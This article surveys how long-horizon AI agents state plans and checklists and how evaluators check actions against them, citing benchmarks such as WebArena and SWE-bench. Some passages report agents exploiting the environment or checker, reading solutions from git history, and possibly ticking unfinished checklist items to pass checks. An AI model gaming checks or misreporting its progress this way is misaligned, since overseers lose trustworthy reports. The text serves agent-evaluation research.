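# Stated Plans in Long-Horizon AI Agents: Up-Front Plans, Running Checklists and Checks on Coherence

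## Agents, trajectories and the plans they state

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads the situation, takes an action with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. Developers use agents to browse websites and repair software, sometimes for hours at a time. Many agents also write down what they intend to do. An agent may state a coarse plan of the whole task before its first substantive action (an *end-to-end plan*) or keep a *running checklist*, a list of steps with their status that it updates as it works, and many agents do both.

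An evaluator can compare an agent's actions with such texts to judge *coherence*, the fit between goal, stated plan and actions over a whole run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes the loss of coherence as an agent silently drifting, forgetting earlier commitments or contradicting itself. It is not obvious which form of plan makes the better standard. An end-to-end plan commits the agent at the start, when it knows least about the task. An agent can update a checklist as it learns, but if it can do so at any time, it can also rewrite the list to match whatever it has just done.

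### The loop and its record

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard form. At step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains all the observations and actions so far. ReAct adds another kind of action, writing a piece of text called a thought. The thought is added to the context, which the model reads before choosing the next step, but it doesn't change the environment or produce an observation.

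Suppose a shopper asks an agent when they last bought shampoo. The agent might write a thought that the order history should have the answer, click the link to past orders, and receive the page as its observation. It might then open the latest order, note that there is no shampoo in it, and work backward through earlier orders until it finds the date.

Yao and colleagues list drawing up a plan, tracking progress and adjusting the plan among the uses of thoughts. A plan in this scheme is therefore just more text in the context, and it affects behaviour only to the extent that the model takes account of it later. Researchers dispute how much the thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on household tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and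 finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. That result concerns an older style of prompting, but it is a reason not to assume that visible reasoning drives the behaviour it accompanies.

The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and runs the loop. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on one set of software tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. The harness also determines whether a plan sits in the standing instructions, whether the agent sees it again later, and whether the agent has a tool for keeping a list. Whether an agent follows its plan therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

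A *trajectory* is the full record of one run's messages, actions and results, in order. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a short one in which the model DeepSeek-R1 repaired a bug inside SWE-agent, a harness for software work. The agent opened the faulty file, `nanops.py` (step 1), then wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug (steps 2–3). It edited the file (step 4), wrote and ran a broader test (steps 5–7), edited the file again to handle corner cases (step 8), and reran the test (step 9) before submitting its patch, the finished change to the code. Developers also log full trajectories for practical reasons. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes teams that search them for failures and then fix the prompts, the tools or the model.

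### The benchmarks

Research on plans leans on a handful of benchmarks, sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring.

Two of them concern the web. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them, including the shampoo question. They score the agent's answer or the state in which it leaves the site, whatever route it took. Some studies use WebArena-Lite, which *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected over 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites, each with a sequence of actions recorded from a person. The task descriptions give high-level goals without step-by-step instructions, as *Synapse* (2023) notes, so any plan has to come from the agent. Zhou and colleagues object to scoring agents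 against recorded sequences, because several routes can reach the same goal.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on 466 questions that are simple for people but require browsing, tools and several kinds of media. People scored 92%, and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The best agents in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later reached about 65% on the public questions.

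SWE-bench Verified is the usual benchmark for software repair. It consists of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, and professional developers checked the issues for fairness. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code. Its patch must pass hidden tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it, as well as tests that check that nothing else broke. In one of the simpler issues, a function called `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 problems from 41 projects. A professional might need hours or days to solve one, and the reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files.

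In Terminal-Bench, agents work at the command line. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of its 89 tasks comes with a written instruction, a sealed software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. ReAct-style loops are still used on this benchmark. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports running GPT-5.5 in one, with keystrokes as its actions. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go to" or "open" to carry out a chore, such as putting a pillow in an armchair (*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, 2026).

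### What a success score leaves open

Nearly all of these benchmarks score a run by its outcome. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that an agent can reach the same outcome by following a deliberate plan, by taking an inefficient path, by memorization or by chance.

Memorization is well documented. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models tested, which came from three companies, could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 returned the exact condition that a human programmer had added to a login function in the web framework Django, given only the task number and a fragment of one sentence about not querying the database without a username. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the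 benchmark "Flawed".

An agent can also find the answer already in its environment. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered the environment of SWE-bench Pro so that agents could not read the solution in the git log, the project's history of changes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, agents tried to exploit the environment or the checking program in 13.8% of runs.

Liu and colleagues provide the best numbers on how much luck affects whether an agent solves an issue. They gave four models 497 SWE-bench Verified issues twice, once with a standard plan in the instructions and once without. Every model did worse overall without the plan, but each also solved some issues that it had failed with the plan: 23 for DeepSeek-V3, 11 for DeepSeek-R1, 28 for Devstral-small and 34 for GPT-5 mini. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments, only 31 of these 96 apparent gains persisted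 (4, 7, 16 and 4 respectively). Even those 31 are doubtful as evidence that the models do better without the plan. With the plan, the models had got stuck on faulty tests they wrote to reproduce the bug. Without it, they skipped that step and wrote a correct patch, which Liu and colleagues think may be because the training data contained the answer.

A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning. Yao and colleagues read a sample of 50 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers to factual questions and found that 6% contained invented facts or reasoning.

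Failure is just as ambiguous, since an agent with a sound strategy can still score zero. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

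Chen and colleagues observe across the literature that a single pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. An average attempt in SWE-Marathon runs to 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a pass/fail result at the end captures little of what happened during the attempt.

Trajectories sometimes show whether an agent recalled a fix or worked it out. In another Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1. This shows that the model was drawing on memory, which a passing score alone would not reveal. But recall does not always leave such a trace, because an agent that already knows the fix can still open the file, write a test and apply the patch in the usual order.

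Nobody can read millions of tokens per run, so evaluators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score a trajectory against written criteria. In WebArena, an early and narrower case, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether an agent's free-text answer meant the same as the reference, so that "2h58min" would match "2 hour 58 minutes". In one of Oota and colleagues' systems, a judge uses a rubric to compare whole trajectories and pick the most promising. Judges' scores need checking because they also come from a language model. In its memorization audit, OpenAI used judge models to grade the evidence, then had people review the strong examples that it published.

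### Where a plan comes from

To ask whether the actions fit the plan, an evaluator first needs a plan, and it can come from three places.

A plan that developers or users supply is an *instructed plan*. The one that Liu and colleagues study has four phases: navigate to the likely location of the bug, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. SWE-agent includes this plan in its standing instructions. The plan is advisory, and the harness does not stop a model from skipping a phase.

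The agent can also write its own plan, called a *declared plan*. Oota and colleagues compare an agent that works without a plan ("flat ReAct") with one that first writes a plan and then keeps it in context during an ordinary ReAct loop ("Plan+ReAct"). They run both on WebArena, Mind2Web, SWE-bench Verified and ALFWorld. Here too, the model can see the plan at every step but never has to follow it.

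A reader can also work out a plan afterwards from the agent's actions. This *inferred plan* is a good way to describe a model's habits. Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the instructions and labelled each action with the phase it seemed to belong to. Devstral-small mostly still went through the four phases in order, with other actions in between, while the two DeepSeek models largely just navigated and patched.

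A plan inferred from an agent's actions is useless as a standard, because it will fit those actions however bad they were. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent looked through some files, edited one and submitted a patch that did not fix the bug. The agent skipped two of the four phases in the instructed plan, but it did everything in the plan that a reader would infer from the run ("find the file, then edit it"). Only an instructed or declared plan, made before the actions it covers, is a commitment that those actions can break. A recorded human route, like those in Mind2Web, also exists beforehand, but if the agent never saw it, a mismatch shows only that the agent went another way.

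An agent that departs from its declared plan contradicts its own statement, whereas an instructed plan is the developer's, and the agent may have good reason to depart from it because the developer wrote it before seeing the bug. The two plans can also conflict. An agent instructed to reproduce the bug may declare a plan that omits that phase and follow the declared plan exactly, and the evaluator then has to decide which plan counts.

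### The two forms side by side

Declared plans come in the two forms from the start of this section, and one of WebArena's longer tasks shows the difference. The user wants a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums, with an efficient route, in the README file of a code repository. Before its first click, an agent might write this end-to-end plan:

1. Find the art museums in Pittsburgh on Wikipedia.
2. Locate them on the map and work out a short route.
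3. Write the route into the repository's README file.

An agent with a running checklist might have this on record halfway through:

- Done: list the art museums from Wikipedia.
- In progress: locate them on the map (two still missing).
- To do: write the route into the README file.

The wording is almost the same, but the checklist also includes claims about which steps are currently complete. An evaluator can test these claims against the trajectory too, for example by checking whether the agent opened Wikipedia and obtained a list. Between checklist updates, an agent may also state a *short-term plan*, which covers the next subgoal or the next few steps and is replaced as the agent proceeds.

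Now suppose that the two missing museums have closed and the agent drops them. This is a *revision* if the agent says so before it moves on, and a *deviation* from the plan in force if it doesn't. The end-to-end plan remains in the trajectory as the agent first wrote it, so an evaluator can still compare "the art museums" with the shorter route. The checklist may show three finished items and no sign of the change, unless the evaluator has kept every earlier version and recorded when in the run the agent wrote each one.

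## Plans of the whole task stated at the start

The three-line plan for the Pittsburgh museum tour is an end-to-end plan partly because it runs from the user's request to the finished README file. Each step stands for a stretch of work, perhaps a dozen clicks, with a result that a reader could recognise. The plan also qualifies because the agent wrote it before its first substantive action, meaning the first action that carries the task forward rather than just looking around. An agent that repairs software may read some code before writing an end-to-end plan, but a plan it writes after editing a file doesn't qualify.

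Such a plan commits the agent to a set of parts, to an order wherever one part needs the result of another, and to a limit on what the task includes. For example, the museum plan includes writing a route into the README but not reorganising the repository. The agent can still choose its clicks, search terms and commands. The format goes back at least to 2023, when researchers had language models play the residents of a simulated town and began each resident's day with a rough plan of five to eight items.

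### A planner and an executor on the web

In *PLAN-AND-ACT*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) split a web agent into two language models: a *planner* that writes the plan and an *executor* that carries it out. They argue that a single model tends to lose sight of the goal when it has to both manage the strategy and pick every click.

The planner receives the user's request and the HTML of the first page. It returns a numbered list of steps, each with a line of reasoning. Its instructions are to use as few steps as possible and to describe what each should accomplish, not how. For example, setting a price range and a star rating together is one good step, but clicking on the search box is too small to be a step. Planning individual clicks and typing would also be impractical, because the planner has seen only the first page and can't know what buttons the later ones contain. The steps still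 have to include specifics, such as the arrival city for a flight, because the executor works from them.

The executor receives the request, the plan, its own earlier actions and the current page. It infers which step it has reached and outputs one action. In one published example, the user asks for a shipping report for a range of dates, and the agent works in an online shop's administration panel.

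| Planner's step | Executor's actions |
|---|---|
| Open the shipping report in the Reports section | Click "Reports"; click "Shipping" |
| Enter the date range | Type the start date; type the end date |
| Generate the report | Click "Show Report" |
| Make sure the whole report is visible | Scroll down |
| Finish with a message that the report exists | Exit with that message |

The plan has five steps for seven actions, which is more detailed than the instructions suggest. On a task this short, a plan differs little from a list of actions.

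A plan fixed at the start can also be too vague. If the user wants to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the first plan can only include a step such as "identify the top contributor and follow them", because the planner has not yet seen the list. Erdogan and colleagues therefore have the planner write a new plan after every action, using the current page and all the earlier plans and actions. Once the executor opens the contributors page, the planner can name the person in the plan. Each new plan covers only the steps still to come, so only the first is an end-to-end plan.

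Existing models were poor at planning for these websites, and recordings of web tasks don't usually come with plans to train on. Erdogan and colleagues worked backwards from trajectories instead:

1. GPT-4o invents new requests modelled on existing ones.
2. An agent attempts them on the websites, and another model filters out the failures.
3. GPT-4o reads each remaining trajectory, writes a plan that fits it, and lists which actions belong to each step.
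4. GPT-4o uses these plans as examples to generate 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans, and then 5,000 aimed at the kinds of request on which the planner had failed.

For the replanning data, GPT-4o sees the actions that come next, so it could easily leak the answer into the plan. The instructions forbid this. GPT-4o may write that the agent should look for a certain order number, but not where in the results that order will appear.

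Unlike the inferred plans from step 3, the trained planner's plans can be used to judge the executor's actions, because the planner writes them before the executor acts. But the executor is a separate model, so when it departs from the plan, it is failing to follow another model's instructions, which is not quite the same as contradicting itself.

The success rates on WebArena-Lite, in percent, show what each addition contributed. The planner and the executor are both versions of Llama-3.3-70B.

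| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on 1,113 examples | Executor trained on 923 further trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained on the benchmark's own training data | 22.42 | 16.36 | 20.60 |
| + plans from generated trajectories | 24.24 | 27.28 | 30.30 |
| + 10,000 generated plans | 27.10 | 38.18 | 39.40 |
| + 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
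| + replanning after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |
| + written reasoning before each output | – | – | 57.58 |

Plans from an untrained planner lowered the best executor's score from 36.97% with no plan to 23.63%. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the drop to plans that did not suit the websites and confused the executor. With the best fixed plans, the same executor reached 43.63%, completing about 11 more of the 165 tasks than it did with no plan. Replanning added about 17 more tasks, and written reasoning another 6.

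These gains don't isolate the effect of having a plan, since the planner also learned from thousands of generated examples about the same websites. The replanning result also involved extra training. Even so, the largest gain over a good fixed plan came from letting the planner rewrite the plan after every click. This makes it harder for an evaluator to compare the agent's actions with a fixed commitment.

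### ExecPlans for long software tasks

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes a much longer kind of plan, written for the company's coding agent Codex. The developer adds a file called `PLANS.md` to the repository, with rules for an "ExecPlan" (execution plan). Another file, `AGENTS.md`, contains an instruction to write an ExecPlan before building a complex feature or restructuring a lot of code. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt, but does not compare this with runs that lacked one.

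The rules assume a reader who has the code, the plan and no other knowledge of the project. An ExecPlan opens with what a user will be able to do after the change and how to see it working. It then covers:

- the relevant files, by full path, and how they fit together
- the sequence of edits, in prose
- the exact commands to run and the output to expect
- the tests that count as acceptance
- ways to retry or undo a risky step
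- the functions and interfaces that must exist at the end

A plan's acceptance criteria have to describe behaviour that a person can check, such as the server giving a normal reply when someone starts it and opens its `/health` address. Adding code called `HealthCheck` doesn't qualify. The rule is also useful for evaluators, because an agent can add the code without making it work.

The agent must also maintain four other sections: "Progress", "Surprises & Discoveries", "Decision Log" and "Outcomes & Retrospective". Only "Progress" may contain a checklist. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells the agent to prefer sentences to lists. It doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that a checklist has too little room for what the plan must include. The plan has to explain the purpose of almost everything in it, and another agent with no memory of the work must be able to restart from the plan alone. Each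 milestone gets a short narrative that covers the goal, the work, the result and the proof.

The agent records small steps in the progress list with tick-boxes and timestamps, and splits any half-finished step into what it has done and what remains. An ExecPlan is therefore an end-to-end plan with a running checklist inside it. The agent also revises the rest of the document as it learns, and must add a note explaining each revision. An evaluator who wants to see the original commitment therefore needs the first version, from the trajectory or the repository's history.

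*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source repositories most often cover implementation steps, files and locations, and testing and validation. It suggests that a plan missing any one of these probably has too little detail to work from.

A plan can have a section on testing and still be incomplete. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents had established before writing code with a validated list of points that a good plan would cover. Averaged over six models, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Coverage fell in the same order for Codex (65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1%) and the open-source agent OpenCode (43.8%, 31.1%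 and 24.8%). An evaluator with a typical plan is therefore better able to notice an edit in the wrong file than a forgotten compatibility requirement.

### How much of the task the first plan covers

An agent may also have to plan before the user has explained everything. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 75 tasks, 25 each from SWE-bench Pro and two other coding benchmarks. The full specification is given to a simulated user, a language model playing a busy and exacting developer. This user starts with a brief request and approves any reasonable plan, then inspects the code after each revision and raises one problem at a time. The agent saves its first plan as `PLAN.md` and commits every revision of the code, so the two can be compared.

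To score a plan, GPT 5.5 first breaks the full specification into 6 to 18 yes-or-no items and gives each a weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the LLM judge and decides which items the plan covers. The coverage score is

$$C = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 100,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the plan covers it and 0 if not. One task asks for a function that converts durations such as "1m1s" into milliseconds. Its 14 items include adding minutes and seconds correctly (7 points), accepting the units in any order (9) and rejecting negative values (8). The judge applies the same items to each revision of the code.

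The first plans of some of the best models covered more than 80% of the goals. By the end of the run, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower. Kimi K2.6 scored much lower, partly because it usually submitted its work after the first correction.

Plans for the same task can score very differently. In one task, the user wanted a library catalogue to match imported authors by their catalogue key first, then by external identifiers, and only then by name and date. The agent also had to merge in new identifiers and report an error on conflicts. GPT 5.5's plan covered nearly all of this and scored 96. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19 because it dealt mainly with looking up external identifiers and left out the catalogue key, the merging and the conflicts, all of which were in the user's opening message. At least in this case,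 the plan scored low more because it didn't use what the user had said than because it failed to guess hidden requirements.

Almost all the models scored lower on the first version of their code than on their plan. Raghavendra and colleagues give two reasons: the judge was more generous to plans than to code, and the agents missed key details when they implemented their plans. They do not separate the two, so we can't infer from the size of the drop how often agents broke their plans. Comparing plan and code item by item would be more informative, particularly for items that the judge credited to the plan but could not find in the code. A person would then need to check whether the plan covered those items or only mentioned them vaguely.

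Coverage measures the quality of a plan, not how closely the agent follows it, so an agent could follow the 19-point plan perfectly and still miss most of the task.

### What an evaluator can check against the plan

Omitted parts are the easiest problem to find. An evaluator can compare the plan with the request before the agent writes any code, which would have been enough to fault Gemini's plan, and can later compare the agent's actions with the plan. GPT 5.5 noted in its plan that the existing code saved only newly created authors, and included a step to save updated ones as well. If the agent had finished without making that change, the evaluator would have known what was missing. Liu and colleagues saw a similar omission when an agent went straight from navigation to patching, though that agent had been instructed to follow a given plan.

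Order is harder to judge, because a numbered list implies more order than most tasks require. When Erdogan and colleagues' agent looks up driving directions, its plan puts the starting point before the destination. Swapping them would do no harm, but starting the search before entering either one would be a real error of order.

According to *LoopsBench* (2026), recorded plans for long coding tasks omit many of the prerequisites between parts of the work. Agents then treated parts as independent when one had to come before the other. An agent can follow such a plan exactly and still do the work in the wrong order.

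An end-to-end plan can also expose work outside the task. GPT 5.5's plan for the library catalogue lists four files to change, two with source code and two with tests. An edit to a fifth file would give the evaluator a reason to look for an explanation, though it would not prove that something had gone wrong, since a coarse plan can't cover every small change. If the plan had only a step such as "improve author matching" instead of a list of files, the evaluator would find it much harder to tell what was out of scope.

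Comparing an agent's actions with its plan mainly misses errors inside a coarse step. In another of Raghavendra and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for counters that measure the data sent over a network connection. The agent wrote the code for them, but one counter, `MuxBytesSent`, stayed at zero. An evaluator comparing the actions with a step such as "add traffic counters" would have marked the step complete.

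Raghavendra and colleagues audited 287 failed runs. About a third of the failure labels were for technical bugs in implementing requirements that the agent had received and understood, and roughly another third were for requirements that it forgot. A plan made at the start can help with forgotten requirements only if the user has already mentioned them, and in this benchmark the user withholds most of them until there is code to criticise. Nearly all the correct patches covered at least 90% of the goals, but agents also failed after covering every goal.

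### When the agent cannot know the steps in advance

Two examples from Erdogan and colleagues show how well an initial plan works when the agent has to discover part of the task as it goes.

In one example, the user asks for the number of successful orders in each month of 2022. The first plan has six steps: open the orders report, set the dates, group the orders by month, generate the report, analyse the results, and give the answer in the requested format. The first four are specific, but "analyse the results" is a placeholder, because the planner hasn't seen the report yet. When the report appears, the planner replaces that step with instructions to read the visible rows, scroll down and read the next ones. It also copies the counts into each new plan.

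The last of these plans lists 11 orders for November, but the agent's final answer is 5. The same plan includes one more scroll, but the executor exits without doing it. The published example may contain a slip, or the agent may have made a mistake. An evaluator with only the first plan would not notice the discrepancy, because the agent opened the report, set the dates, looked at the results and gave an answer in the right format. Only the later plans contain the intermediate counts needed to detect it.

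In the other example, the first plan is more useful. The user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The first plan is to search for libraries at CMU, choose one and get directions. The search returns nothing, so the planner writes a new plan to search for libraries *near* CMU and pick the closest. The planner explains the change, so it is a revision, not a deviation. But the closest library might not belong to the university, so an agent that followed the new plan perfectly could answer a different question from the one the user asked. The original step, "select a library at CMU", makes that easy to see.

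It is not clear that agents should avoid planning ahead when they can't see their whole environment. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that commit to a long plan based on assumptions about what they haven't seen with planners that cover only what they have observed. Across three models and two test domains, both strategies reached similar accuracy. The cautious planners had fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model. A failed step in a long plan may therefore mean only that the agent guessed wrong about something it couldn't see, which is not in itself incoherent.

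A planner can also account for uncertainty by including conditional steps. Erdogan and colleagues allow steps such as narrowing the filters if a search returns more than 100 results. For the library task, the first plan could have included a step such as "search for libraries at CMU, and if there are none, look up the university's libraries by name". The agent could then have changed its search without departing from the plan, but settling for any nearby library would still have been a departure.

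## Running checklists and short-term plans

When the search for a library at CMU returned no results, the planner had to change a plan it had already committed to. An agent has less to revise if it commits to fewer steps in advance. It can keep a running checklist, adding, rewording and ticking off items as it works, or write a short-term plan that covers only what comes next.

A checklist can show unfinished work that a short-term plan leaves out. Halfway through the museum tour, a short-term plan might be "find the last two museums on the map". If the agent found them and then stopped, only a checklist would show that the README was unfinished, because the short-term plan didn't include it.

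Some systems fall between the two. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, have a single model write a subgoal, work on it and decide when it has met it. The model's context at step $t$ is then

$$m_t = (g_0, s_0, \dots, g_{n-1}, s_{n-1}, g_n, a_{n0}, o_{n1}, \dots),$$

where $g_i$ is a subgoal and $s_i$ is a summary of what happened while the agent pursued it. Only the current subgoal, $g_n$, keeps its full actions ($a$) and observations ($o$), though the model can retrieve the details of an earlier one. The result resembles the top half of a checklist, with a growing list of past steps and nothing about future ones. With GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, success on five simulated tasks rose from 21% to 42%. Each summary includes a judgement on whether the agent met the subgoal, and in these experiments the same model did the work and wrote the summary. An evaluator therefore needs the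 original actions as well, to check the summaries against.

### A to-do tool, step by step

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, print the complete instructions for a to-do tool called `update_plan`. The model calls it in the same way as it calls a file editor. A run goes as follows:

1. The standing instructions tell the model that its first action must be a call to `update_plan` if the task has about three or more steps. Until a list exists, the harness adds a reminder to make one before doing anything else.
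2. The model sends a list. Each item has a description in the imperative ("Fix the parser in foo.py"), a status (pending, in progress or completed) and the same description in the continuous form ("Fixing the parser"), presumably for display to a user.
3. The model marks exactly one item as in progress and works on it with its other tools.
4. Before every later turn, the harness shows the model the current list. It inserts a fresh copy each time and leaves no old copies in the conversation.
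5. The model marks an item as completed the moment it finishes it, without saving up several to tick together. It also adds any new tasks that it discovers.
6. For each change, the model sends the complete list again, and the new list replaces the old one. The tool doesn't accept partial edits. The harness holds the list in memory and doesn't write it to a file.

Two of these rules are particularly useful to an evaluator. If the model keeps exactly one item in progress and ticks it off promptly, the evaluator can match each action to the item in progress in the latest list before that action. Without these rules, the evaluator would have to guess which item the agent was working on.

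The model writes the first list before it opens any files. This list is an end-to-end plan by the definition used so far, but it usually has little detail, and the model can add more only in later versions. For the `kernS` bug, the first list could hardly contain more than "find the function, reproduce the crash, fix it, run the tests".

The checklist relies on the model to update it accurately. Its items have no field for evidence, so the model can mark one as completed without pointing to a test result or a changed file. Fan and colleagues found that the tool helped the weakest of their four models solve more tasks and mainly made the strongest ones cheaper to run, but they did not measure whether the models had finished the items they marked as completed.

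### From an approved plan to a to-do list

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source terminal coding agent that reads the code before it plans. If the user types `/plan` or asks the agent to "design" a change, the main agent starts a *subagent*, a second agent with its own context. The subagent can read and search files but has no tools for changing them. It writes a plan file with seven sections: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the implementation steps, the verification criteria and the risks.

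The user then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. After approval, the main agent works through the steps and tracks its progress with to-do tools. If a failing test uncovers a deeper problem, the main agent can rerun the planner to revise the plan.

An evaluator of such a run can compare the plan file, which the user approved, with the to-do list, which is the main agent's working version of the plan. If the plan calls for a test with an empty input and no item on the list covers it, the evaluator can spot a likely omission before the agent edits anything. With Fan and colleagues' tool, there is no earlier document to compare the first list with.

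Bui found that the model follows long lists of instructions less reliably in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls. A common symptom was the agent declaring the task finished with half of its list incomplete. OpenDev therefore checks the list whenever the agent tries to stop, and inserts a message naming any unfinished items. It does this at most twice, then lets the agent stop. It also inserts messages when the agent does not follow through on an approved plan, or keeps working after completing every item.

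These coherence checks run during the task and take little compute because the harness only has to read the statuses. The weakness of reading only the statuses is that an agent can pass the check by ticking off unfinished items instead of doing the remaining work.

In early versions of OpenDev, subagents also had to-do tools and conflicted with the main agent when both tried to update the list at once. Bui now reserves the tools for the main agent. This keeps the list consistent, but some of the work on a ticked item may be hidden from an evaluator. The main agent might ask a subagent to find every function that calls `kernS`, receive a short summary, and tick the item. OpenDev does not save subagents' messages with the session, so an evaluator who has only the saved session can't tell how thorough the search was.

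### One subgoal at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, study short-term plans in a system with two roles. A planner sets a subgoal based on the current state of the environment. An actor, which does the same job as the executor in Erdogan and colleagues' web agent, takes actions towards the latest subgoal and reports its progress. When the actor finishes or gets stuck, the planner sets a new subgoal.

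This arrangement can fail even if the actor follows instructions, because the two roles may interpret the current state differently. In one example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far right. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

To detect such disagreements, Li and colleagues have both roles fill in the same short form about the current state, with a fixed set of possible answers for each field. The fields cover things like the identity of an object or whether the conditions for an action hold. Neither role sees the other's form. If $v^{\text{plan}}[f]$ and $v^{\text{act}}[f]$ are the answers for field $f$, there is a mismatch at a handoff when

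$$d = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists f : v^{\text{plan}}[f] \neq v^{\text{act}}[f]\right] = 1,$$

that is, when the roles differ on at least one field. A program can make this comparison without knowing the true state.

Mismatches were common in Sokoban and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Even when the same model played both roles, they occurred at 26.5% of handoffs for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 41.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Difficulty reading screenshots explains much of this, since the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5% when the models received a text description instead. Random variation between answers does not explain all of it, because on 300 fixed screens, Opus 5's answers differed between roles 22.8 percentage points more often than they differed within the same role.

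Li and colleagues report that 85% of failed runs contained at least one mismatch and 31.1% contained a departure from a subgoal. The 85% figure is not very surprising, because if handoffs were independent, a run with only five of them would contain a mismatch about 79% of the time at Opus 5's rate of mismatches per handoff, whether the run succeeded or failed.

Their interventions are better evidence that mismatches do harm. In one set of cases, the planner had set a subgoal that the actor could not carry out, so the actor should have handed control back. GPT-5.6-sol did this in 0.4% of cases, and in 94.5% when the researchers gave it the relevant facts about the state. Random facts or irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Without the relevant facts, the actor almost always persisted with an impossible subgoal, and an evaluator who checked only whether it was pursuing its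 subgoal might have given it a perfect score.

ConPAct, the remedy Li and colleagues propose, pauses the environment when the two forms conflict and shows both roles the disputed fields. The planner and actor look again, discuss the conflict, and revise their answers and, if necessary, the subgoal or action. The run resumes when they agree or reach the discussion limit. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and GPT-5.6-terra as actor, success on MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. Supplying the true state to the same pair had a larger effect in another test. Mismatches fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. But that test gave the models correct information as well as agreement, and two roles can agree on a wrong description, so it can't show how much agreement alone helps.

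A subgoal such as "push the upper box onto the target" states the agent's intention, while the form records the facts the agent assumed. With both, an evaluator can distinguish an actor that ignored the subgoal from one that pursued it under false assumptions about the board. Among the runs in which an LLM judge found that the actor had pursued every subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one mismatch.

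Running checklists and short-term plans can't give a view of the whole task. Even if each subgoal follows sensibly from the last and the actor carries out every one, the sequence can drift away from the user's request, as could have happened in the library search.

### Who may tick an item

In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model that does the work also marks it as done, as do OpenDev's main agent and HiAgent. This is convenient because the model already has a record of what it just tried, but it makes the list a self-report.

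*C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a system for creating test environments, with 5,571 tools from 204 applications such as Gmail and GitHub. The agent that Xi and colleagues run there has a planner and an actor. Before the run begins, the planner breaks the task into a graph of subgoals. After each step by the actor, the planner checks the result against the current subgoal and marks that subgoal Complete or Pending. It also corrects the actor when the actor strays or stalls. The run ends when every subgoal is complete, or when the agent reaches a limit on turns or repeated inaction.

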